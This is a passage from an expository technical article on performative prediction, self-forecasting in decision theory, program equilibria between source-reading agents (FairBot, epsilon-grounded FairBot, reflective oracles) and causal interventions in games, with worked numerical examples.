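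The company can avoid the problem if it knows how it will use the forecast. It can pay the adviser according to whether the campaign succeeds, so that the adviser also loses by misleading it. If the company knows that the two success rates differ by more than 0.2, it can add a bonus of at most 0.2 for accuracy. The bonus rewards an accurate forecast for the chosen campaign but is too small to make the adviser prefer the worse campaign.

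Boeken and colleagues also suggest estimating the uncertainty that would remain under perfect knowledge and subtracting it from the loss. In the table above, this leaves only the error column, which is zero at 0.6 and 0.04 at 1. The estimate requires at least two comparable outcomes under the same forecast for each action taken, which a risk model covering thousands of patients may provide but a single election cannot.

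### Refitting to the data a forecast produces

An editor who doesn't know g can still find the correct forecast by trial and error. Starting with a forecast of 0, the editor sees the event happen 30% of the time and prints 0.3. The event then happens 45% of the time, and the next forecasts are 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. Machine learning engineers do the same when they retrain a model on data that its earlier version influenced. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalized this loop in 2020 as *performative prediction*.

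"Performative Prediction" separates two goals that are the same when predictions have no influence. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. In the example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. An editor who prints 0.6 sees the event happen 60% of the time, and no other figure fits those data better. The data don't show that printing 1 would lead to a smaller loss.

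For honest forecasting, stability is the better goal. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper rule, a stable forecast is always correct. But a correct forecast may still have a very high loss. If an event's probability always equals the published forecast, every forecast is correct, and ½ has the largest expected Brier loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can pass every test of whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, within any group of cases, while having the highest possible loss.

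Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the 2020 theorem on when retraining converges. It covers losses whose curvature in the model's parameters is at least γ and whose gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data. If a unit change in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε, and εβ/γ is below 1, then retraining is a contraction. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges. For the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε in the example is 0.5, so the distance to 0.6 halves each round.

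### Several forecasters

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to several decision makers whose models affect the same population. Again, the forecasts that are stable under refitting can differ from those that serve each party's own interest. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts p and q, and the event's probability is 0.3 + 0.25p + 0.25q. If each keeps refitting to what it observes, both end up at 0.6. But if each minimizes its expected Brier loss and knows how its own forecast affects the event, its best forecast is 0.35 plus half the other's forecast. In the resulting Nash equilibrium, both publish 0.7, and the event's probability is 0.65.

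A single newspaper with all the influence would print 1 for an event with probability 0.8, an error of 0.2. Dividing the influence between two newspapers reduces the error to 0.05. If ten newspapers shared it equally, each would print about 0.611, and the event's probability would be about 0.606. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where the equilibrium forecast is close to correct if each trader has little weight.

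### When the influence is strong

The 2020 theorem doesn't apply when a forecast strongly affects its outcome. In the steeper market, firms that believe a forecast F make 12 − 2F. The correct forecast is 4, but an editor who starts anywhere else and always prints the last observed output as the next forecast moves further from 4 each time, as the firms did when they responded to each other.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge. Each new model minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of its own prediction. Suppose the outcome is s + βp, where s is fixed, p is the current prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. The next prediction is then (s + βp)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges if 1 + δ > |β|. In the steep market, s = 12 and β = −2, so δ = 2 is enough, and the forecast settles at 2.4.

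But at a forecast of 2.4 the firms make 7.2, so the journal has settled on a forecast that is only a third of actual output. Hardt's result concerns models that predict a value for each of many items. If the feedback is equally strong for all items, the limit is proportional to the fixed part of each value, such as the underlying quality of a video on a platform. With positive feedback and a large enough penalty, the limit therefore ranks the videos by quality, even though the predicted watch times may be far off. A ranking may be enough for a video platform, but not for a forecaster who has to predict quantities accurately.

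Hardt also shows how to recover the correct forecast. With the penalty, an editor who starts at 5 next prints 0.67 and then 3.56. The forecast changes by −4.33 and then by 2.89, which is −⅔ times the first change. Multiplying −⅔ by 1 + δ = 3 gives the feedback β = −2. Any one step then gives the fixed part, 12, so the correct forecast is 12/(1 + 2) = 4. This works before the forecasts converge, but only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds.

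Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about the response, so it can jump. They let the forecaster choose at random from several models instead of requiring a single stable one. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the combined data that the mixture produces. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could print 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Outbreaks would then happen half the time, and no single figure would improve on the mixture's average loss by more than about 0.005.

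For losses that are convex in the model's parameters, their method finds a mixture within ε of stability after roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/ε. The difference matters to a large platform that collects plenty of data daily but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can use far fewer deployments in the worst case. When the response is weak enough, in roughly the sense of the 2020 theorem, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

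A stable mixture achieves less than a correct forecast. An outbreak always follows a forecast of 0.50 and never follows a forecast of 0.51, so the forecasts are right only on average over many occasions. That is little help to someone deciding what to do about the next outbreak.

### Predicting one's own act

An agent that faces a good predictor has to forecast itself. Suppose A's manager knows that B's manager predicts her accurately. If she expects to make 10, she should expect B's manager to foresee this and make 7, but her best response to 7 is 8.5. Her best response matches her forecast only if she expects to make 8, the equilibrium output, so she can predict that output and then produce it.

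Some self-forecasts help to bring about the result. In *Epistemic Decision Theory*, Hilary Greaves (2013) imagines a man about to leap over a chasm, where his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any level of confidence he adopts is then a correct forecast. He has good reason to be confident because he wants to live, but confidence fits the facts no better than doubt does.

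In the Death in Damascus problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, an agent who becomes certain of what he will do gains a reason to do otherwise. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has chosen which of the two cities to wait in, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. If the man becomes sure that he will flee, he has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo, and so to stay in Damascus, and likewise he has reason to flee if he becomes sure that he will stay.

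Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If Death never errs, p is also his probability that Death is in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so going to Aleppo is worth 1 − p and staying is worth p. He should stay if p is above ½ and go if it is below. The only self-forecast that doesn't undermine itself is p = ½. This resembles the outbreak, with the man in the role of the authorities, except that at p = ½ he is indifferent between going and staying. If the journey reduced the value of going by 0.2, the two options would be equally good at p = 0.4.

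Brian Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, treats such reasoning as a step-by-step process. The agent moves some probability towards the act that currently looks better, works out what this implies about the predictor, and evaluates the acts again. Suppose the man starts at p = 0.7 and in each round changes p by a quarter of the difference in value between going and staying. Then p falls to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, approaching ½. If he instead became certain in each round of whichever act looked better, he would switch back and forth forever.

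Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) and James Joyce's *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) also have the agent deliberate until its opinions about its own act are in equilibrium. Joyce argues that the man's own inclination is evidence he already has about where Death is, so if he acted on the first calculation, he would be acting on incomplete information. Once the man reaches ½, he judges both acts equally good, and Joyce allows him to choose either.

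But the man must choose one city. Once he sets out for Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting there, and he will wish he had stayed. Defenders can reply that this is new evidence, which calls for a new decision if he can still turn back. That reply explains why choosing Aleppo was permissible, but if he can always turn back, he may keep doing so and never reach either city. Some philosophers, notably Isaac Levi, reject the initial assumption that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while still deciding between them.

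A self-forecast of ½ is correct only if it matches the probability of the act, and being undecided doesn't make a person's choice random. If some habit or passing mood always breaks the tie in favour of Aleppo, the true probability is 1, and a predictor who knows about the habit will be in Aleppo. By the causal calculation each act is worth ½, yet the man still expects to die, because he believes that Death has foreseen whichever act he chooses. Tossing a coin that Death can't predict would give him a real one-half chance of surviving and make his self-forecast correct. Reflective oracles, a device for programs that reason about each other, build in this kind of randomness.

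## Agents that predict each other by simulation or proof

Every equilibrium so far has relied on the assumption that forecasts are correct. A program has to compute its forecast in a finite number of steps, which is hard when the program it is forecasting is also forecasting it. Researchers have found several ways to handle this loop.

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives each player a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

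In the *program game* version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. A more robust program has to base its action on a prediction of what its opponent will do.

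### Why running the opponent fails

The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. If both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses an action. This regress doesn't depend on how many solutions the equations have. If the two firms' programs each ran the other and output the best response, they would never finish, even though (8, 8) is the only solution.

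No other deterministic method can work against every opponent, as a diagonal argument shows. Suppose a predictor program takes any program's source code, always halts, and forecasts whether that program will output 0 or 1. One can then write a program that applies the predictor to its own source code and outputs the opposite of the forecast, so the predictor is wrong about that program.

Opponents of this kind occur in ordinary games. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other doesn't. If two deterministic programs each choose the best reply to what they predict the other will do, at least one prediction must be wrong, because no pair of choices suits both players.

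Extra computing power doesn't help. A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, could predict every ordinary program. But it couldn't predict every machine with the same device, because such a machine could look up the forecast about itself and do the opposite (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). The economist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

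The diagonal argument rules out only a deterministic predictor that is right about *every* program of its own kind. A program can still predict many opponents correctly, and if a program acts at random, others may be able to forecast the probabilities of its actions correctly.

### Stopping the simulation at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a small change to the program that runs its opponent. The new program, called ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

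1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The simulation therefore halts with probability 1, after 1/ε levels on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and fewer than 1 run in 100 goes beyond 100 levels. The program at the last level cooperates, the one above it does the same, and so on up to the real programs, so both always cooperate.

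The change also gives the equations a unique solution. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two programs cooperate. Plain copying gives x = y and y = x, which any shared probability satisfies. The new program gives

x = ε + (1 − ε)y

y = ε + (1 − ε)x

These equations are a contraction with L = 1 − ε, and their only solution is x = y = 1.

In a causal graph, each simulated program gets its own node, with an arrow to the program that ran it, so the loop becomes a finite chain of random length. The managers who each reasoned for three steps imagined rivals who stopped after two, but here every level runs the program the opponent actually submitted, with the same chance of stopping. The simulated action therefore has the same probability distribution as the real one.

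A player facing this program does best by cooperating, as long as ε isn't too large. If the player cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The player's expected payoff is three times that probability plus 1 − p, or

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

This payoff rises with p when ε is below 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives. A constant defector gets 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 when ε is 0.05. A smaller ε reduces the defector's gain but makes the simulation longer. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) calls the repeated simulation wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognise the pattern and sample the number of levels directly.

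The two firms could use the same method. Suppose each firm's program makes 12 units with probability ε, and otherwise runs the rival's program and makes the best response to its output. A firm then makes 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and so on, depending on how many levels the simulation runs. With ε = 0.05, about 74% of runs end within 0.1 of 8, and the average is 8.14. Replacing 12 with 8 in the programs would remove the error, but the programmer would have to solve the equations first. In the steeper market the programs still halt, but each extra level moves the output further from the solution.

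With three players, the simulations can multiply forever. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε = 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the process has only about a 5% chance of halting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation a program will use. Each program removes one or more numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it to the programs it runs, so they always have fewer levels left.

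With the shared random sequence, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based program can do this in every game without shared randomness.

### Proving that the opponent cooperates

A program can also predict its opponent by reasoning about the opponent's code instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs.

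The loop seems to return when FairBot meets a copy of itself. As with the two copiers, both cooperating and both defecting are solutions. But Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots always cooperate. His argument uses Löb's theorem. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". The theorem states:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof in Peano arithmetic, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this statement only if it can prove P itself.

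The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. It is also provable that S is provable, because a proof can be checked step by step. P is therefore provable, and so P is true by □P → P. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. The whole argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so S is provable, and therefore P is too.

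To apply the theorem, let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. From the two programs' code, we get

□B → A

□A → B

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates.

Both programs cooperate, rather than defect, because each looks for a proof that the other *cooperates*. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that the argument also works with the labels swapped. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, both defect. The choice of what to prove therefore selects between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

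This choice can also lead to an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the two traders send programs to decide whether to go to the market. The first program goes if it can prove that the second goes, and otherwise stays at home. The second stays at home if it can prove that the first stays, and otherwise goes. For either program to find its proof, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the other program's search fails. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that any particular statement is unprovable, because this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so the first program stays at home and the second goes.

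No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so a working FairBot must limit its search to proofs up to some maximum length. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds under such a limit. Two limited FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do some that use different axioms. Each program's action depends only on the two source codes, so a causal graph needs arrows from both codes to both actions, but no cycle. As in the modified Transparent Newcomb problem, the forecast is about a rule, so if a hardware fault made one FairBot defect, the other would still cooperate.

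FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when defecting would score 4. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues introduce PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. This second proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs that assumption against FairBot, because proving that FairBot defects requires proving that FairBot's search fails. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a constant cooperator.

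### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues give programs a device that can answer questions about other programs with the same device. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. This *reflective oracle*, O, takes a machine M and a probability p, and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no to the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may flip coins and may itself ask O questions, including questions about M. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle must meet two conditions:

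- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1 and the machine would always output 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would always answer 0 and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly ½, and the oracle must answer 1 half the time.

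The same randomness would help the outbreak forecaster, who had no correct probability to publish. Suppose the authorities instead ask a reflective oracle whether the probability of an outbreak is above ½, and impose distancing if it answers yes. The oracle then answers yes half the time, and the probability of an outbreak is exactly ½.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists is a fixed-point argument. It starts from a table that lists a probability of answering 1 for every question and a probability of outputting 1 for every machine. The entries may contradict each other, so the proof defines how to correct them:

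1. A machine's corrected probability comes from its first step. If this is a coin flip, the corrected value is the weighted average of the entries for the two machines that could result. If it is a question to the oracle, the table's entry for that question gives the weights.
2. The corrected probability for the question (M, p) is 1 if M's entry is above p and 0 if it is below. If the entry equals p, any number from 0 to 1 will do.

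A table can have many corrections because of the last case, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Kakutani's theorem generalises it to functions whose values are sets. It requires each table's set of corrections to be nonempty and convex. Also, if a sequence of tables and a corresponding sequence of their corrections both converge, the second limit must be a correction of the first. Random answers make it possible to meet these conditions, because they let an entry at the threshold take any value from 0 to 1. As the table is infinite, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which guarantees that some table is one of its own corrections. Such a table describes a reflective oracle.

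To choose between two actions, an agent first scales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. It then describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (value of action 1 − value of action 0)

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, so it never has to simulate its opponent. It takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 otherwise.

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the player who wants a match shows heads, and q the probability that the other player does. If p were above ½, the other player would always show tails, so the first player would too, and p would be 0. If p were below ½, p would be 1 by the same reasoning. So p is ½, and so is q. The oracle's random answers provide all the randomness the players need.

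Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on the questions they ask. So the agents play a Nash equilibrium under every reflective oracle, and every Nash equilibrium can arise from some reflective oracle.

### What the oracle leaves open

For the two traders, one oracle makes both stay at home, another makes both go, and a third makes each go with probability 1/3. The traders' programs are the same in all three cases, so the oracle is the selection rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. If the traders used different oracles, one might go while the other stayed at home. A model with a reflective oracle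 therefore describes agents who already share an equilibrium, but not how they came to share it.

The oracle doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe follow causal decision theory, so they treat the other player's action as fixed. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, defecting is worth ¼ more than cooperating, so the machine for "defect" outputs 1 with probability 5/8 and the oracle must answer yes. Both players therefore defect, even if they are copies of the same program.

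*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it expects its copy to cooperate if it cooperates, so cooperating can be its best choice. A reflective oracle can make the forecasts consistent in both cases, so whether such agents cooperate depends on how they use their forecasts.

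Another approach is to build cooperation into the program. *Prediction based robust cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability it forecasts for its opponent. Two NicerBots can both follow this rule only by always cooperating, since neither probability can go above 1. But NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, because a player who cooperates with probability 1 − ε against NicerBot still faces certain cooperation and gains by defecting the rest of the time.

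### Learning to predict an unknown opponent

An agent that can't read its opponent's code has to learn from experience. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using, and updates it as they play. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player responds optimally to its beliefs and each player's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. They proved that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

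This condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also responding optimally to a prior, so the set of strategies that the agents consider must contain the optimal responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small set that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. But if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, the optimal response may no longer be in the set. If we add that response, we need to add another, and so on.

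Leike and colleagues' solution is the set of all strategies that a coin-flipping program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. The set includes every computable strategy. It also includes the optimal responses, because finding one means comparing expected payoffs, which the oracle can do.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, although the program cannot compute how close they are. At stage k, their algorithm assigns each of the first k questions a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, then runs the machines in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions. It refines assignments that pass, and goes back to try others when no refinement passes.

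Agents may also have to learn the rules of the game. An agent that acts optimally given its prior may never learn enough, because it avoids any action it initially believes is dangerous, even if the action is safe. Leike and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one they don't know in advance.

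Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which was about players who respond optimally to their beliefs. They prove convergence for such players when the game is known and repeats forever and the players' beliefs cover the oracle-based set of strategies. Unknown games still require Thompson sampling, and each agent's prior must give positive probability to its actual environment. In that case, they show that there are limit-computable strategies whose probability of being approximate best responses approaches 1 over time. The theorem as stated doesn't give the speed of convergence.

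### How the constructions compare

| | Truncated simulation | Proof search | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there always an outcome? | Two of these programs halt with probability 1; three or more need shared randomness or another method | Yes, if the search has a length limit | Yes, for agents that choose by asking the oracle |
| Is the outcome unique? | Yes, for two ε-grounded FairBots | Yes, but it depends on what the programs try to prove | No, each Nash equilibrium has its own oracle |
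| What does it cost? | About 1/ε levels of simulation | A search through all proofs up to the limit | No program can compute it exactly |
| What if the opponent defects 5% of the time? | The program defects slightly less than 5% of the time | FairBot finds no proof and always defects | A causal decision theorist already defects |

Truncated simulation is unaffected by changes to the opponent's code that leave its behaviour the same. So is proof search, provided it can prove that the behaviour is the same. Simulation has a practical advantage when the opponent is hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which a program can run even if it can't prove anything useful about the network's output.

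Oesterheld shows, again by Löb's theorem, that the proof-based FairBot and the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. So if such a proof exists, the ε-grounded program cooperates. Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that it cooperates, which is the proof FairBot needs. PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against a constant defector. The ε-grounded program does so only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if that probability is enough to pass the test.

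## Computing the effects of interventions

Once a model has exactly one solution, and the modeller can explain why the agents would be at that solution, the modeller can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. For hormones or springs, the modeller only has to specify which variable changes and how, but for agents who act on forecasts, the effects also depend on which agents hear of the change before they choose.

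### The procedure

1. Say what changes: the value of a variable, or the rule that sets it.
2. Say which agents know of the change when they choose, and what each believes the others know.
3. Replace the equation for whatever changes. If an agent doesn't know of the change, keep its forecast at the old value.
4. Check again that the equations have exactly one solution, since an intervention can remove it.
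5. Solve them.
6. Compare the result with the old solution.

The table applies these steps to the two firms, starting from a = b = 8. The last two rows include the new machine, which adds 3 units to A's output and so raises the constant in A's equation from 12 to 15.

| Change | Who knows | Equations | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A's output at 10 | Both firms | a = 10, b = 12 − ½a | 10 | 7 |
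| Fix A's output at 10 | Only A | a = 10, b = 12 − ½ × 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Raise A's constant to 15 | Both firms | a = 15 − ½b, b = 12 − ½a | 12 | 6 |
| Raise A's constant to 15 | Only A | a = 15 − ½ × 8, b = 12 − ½ × 8 | 11 | 8 |

In the last row, A knows that B hasn't heard of the machine and correctly expects B to make 8. If A wrongly thought that B had heard of it, A would expect B to make 6 and would make 12 itself, but B would still make 8.

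For do(a = 10), an SCM with the graph a ⇄ b always gives b = 7, because its equation for b uses A's actual output. This amounts to assuming that B knows about every intervention on A. To model a secret change, the modeller has to put B's forecast of A's output back into the equation and hold it at 8.

The difference matters to A. If B knows that A has to make 10 units, B cuts its output from 8 to 7, and A's profit rises from 64 to 10 × (24 − 17) = 70. If B doesn't know, it still makes 8, and A's profit falls to 10 × (24 − 18) = 60. Someone who ran only experiments hidden from B would wrongly conclude that A couldn't gain by publicly committing to 10 units.

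### Before or after the agents settle their rules

Hammond and colleagues build this difference into their causal models of games. A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agents choose their decision rules, so they can take it into account. The modeller computes its effect by changing the game and then solving it. A *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards, and the agents keep their rules even if, as Kenton and colleagues point out, those rules no longer make sense. The modeller computes this effect by solving the original game and then applying the intervention to the result.

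If both firms learn of the machine while they are still planning, they face a new game, in which A makes 12 and B makes 6. If it arrives after both have settled on 8, A makes 11 and B still makes 8. Hammond and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents know when they decide, although the names suggest timing. If A had installed the machine a year ago and kept it secret, B would still make 8.

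In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes one of the extra nodes, such as A's decision rule, and a post-policy intervention changes the variable itself, such as A's output. With a single agent, the modeller can usually treat a change to how a variable responds as a change to either node. With several agents, arrows run from one agent's rule to another's, so only a change to a rule can spread to other agents' rules.

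The answers can differ widely, as in the example of a worker who may go to university to impress an employer. If someone forces the worker to go without the employer's knowledge, Hammond and colleagues give the expected payoff as −1.5 or 3.5, compared with 3.5 or 4 for a worker who is seen to have gone by choice. The −1.5 comes from an equilibrium in which workers never go, so the employer never has to apply its rule for graduates, which may be to reject them. If a public lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, the employer can't tell from a degree how hard-working someone is. Its best rule is then to hire everyone, and the expected payoff is 4.25. Workers don't go at random in this way in any equilibrium of the original game, so nobody could learn the lottery's effect by observing those equilibria.

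Often some agents know about a change and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to agents who each see only some of the interventions. If B hears about the machine but A's manager doesn't, A plans for 8 and makes 11, and B, expecting this, makes 6.5. The paper defines four primitive types of intervention and proves that any valid causal intervention on a game is equivalent to a combination of them. After three of the four types, the modeller must also work out again which rules and parameters matter to each agent's rule.

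### The equilibrium multiplier

The machine adds 3 units to A's output directly, but when both firms know of it, A's output rises by 4. In a linear model, one formula gives the total effect of any such change. As before, (I − B)x = u, where the matrix B (not the firm) holds the slopes of the responses and u the constants and noise. If an intervention adds d to u, the new solution x′ satisfies (I − B)x′ = u + d. Subtracting the old equation gives

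x′ − x = (I − B)⁻¹d

So the total effect is (I − B)⁻¹ times the direct effect, the same formula Dadgostari and Nazemi use for linear games. For the two firms, the inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. The direct effect of the machine is 3 on A and 0 on B, so a rises by 4 and b falls by 2.

The factor 4/3 is 1/(1 − ¼), where ¼ is the product of the two slopes. It is also the sum of the series 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, which describes rounds of adjustment. A makes 3 more units, B responds by cutting 1.5, A then adds 0.75, and so on. A's additions total 3 × 4/3 = 4, and B's cuts total 1.5 × 4/3 = 2.

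For firms that choose only once, the rounds correspond to layers of knowledge. If B doesn't know of the machine, A makes 11. If B knows but thinks A still expects 8, B makes 6.5. If A knows all this, A makes 15 − 3.25 = 11.75. Each further layer adds the next term, and the multiplier of 4/3 requires every layer. Applying it to firms that have only heard a rumour of the machine will probably overstate the effect.

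In general, the series is I + B + B² + …, and multiplying the sum of its first n + 1 terms by I − B gives I − Bⁿ⁺¹. The series therefore adds up to the inverse of I − B only if the powers of B shrink to zero, which is also the condition for repeated full adjustment to converge. In the steeper market, where the slopes are −2, the series for A is 1 + 4 + 16 + …, which grows without limit, although the inverse still gives −1/3.

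Three firms with the original slopes are a borderline case. If one firm gets the machine, the inverse gives a rise of 4.5 for that firm and a fall of 1.5 for each of the others, so their outputs go from 6 each to 10.5, 4.5 and 4.5. Adding up the rounds doesn't give these figures, because the first firm's running total ends up alternating between values close to 4 and 5. The correct rise, 4.5, is halfway between them.

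Fixing A's output, unlike raising its constant, stops A from responding to the other firms. With two firms this breaks the loop, so each unit added to a lowers b by ½, with no multiplier. With a third firm, C, each unit lowers b by only 1/3, because B and C still respond to each other. Dividing the inverse's entry for A's effect on B by its entry for A's effect on itself gives the same result, −½ ÷ 3/2 = −1/3, because B and C respond to a rise in a in the same way whatever caused it.

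### Changing payoffs, forecasts, players and conventions

Dadgostari and Nazemi sort interventions on a game into four families, according to whether they change a mechanism, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule. In each case the modeller edits the game and solves it again. Fixing a variable with the ordinary do-operator changes a mechanism, and only some of the other interventions can be expressed with that operator.

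An intervention can fix a forecast, just as it can fix an output, if the model includes the forecast as a variable. Suppose someone convinces A that B will make 10. This intervention replaces the equation "A's forecast of b = b" with "A's forecast of b = 10", and A makes 7. If B knows that A has been misled, B makes 8.5. A graph with only a ⇄ b can't represent this intervention, because it doesn't separate A's forecast from B's output.

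Suppose the government intervenes on A's payoff by paying it a subsidy of 6 per unit. A's profit becomes a × (30 − a − b), so its best response is 15 − ½b. If both firms know of the subsidy, A makes 12 units and B makes 6, as with the machine. If neither knows of it, they each still make 8, whereas a machine that neither foresaw would still have raised A's output to 11. The do-operator replaces an equation with a value, so it can't change A's best response from 12 − ½b to 15 − ½b. But if the modeller includes the subsidy s as a variable from the start, with a = 12 + ½s − ½b, then do(s = 6) gives a = 15 − ½b.

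If B leaves the market, A makes 12, which is also the result of do(b = 0). The do-operator can't represent a third firm entering, because the newcomer's output isn't in the model and each existing firm's equation needs a new term for it. The operator also can't change the selection rule or release a variable that someone has been holding fixed. A new selection rule wouldn't affect the two firms, which have only one equilibrium, but under it the two traders might go to market instead of staying at home.

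### What would have happened

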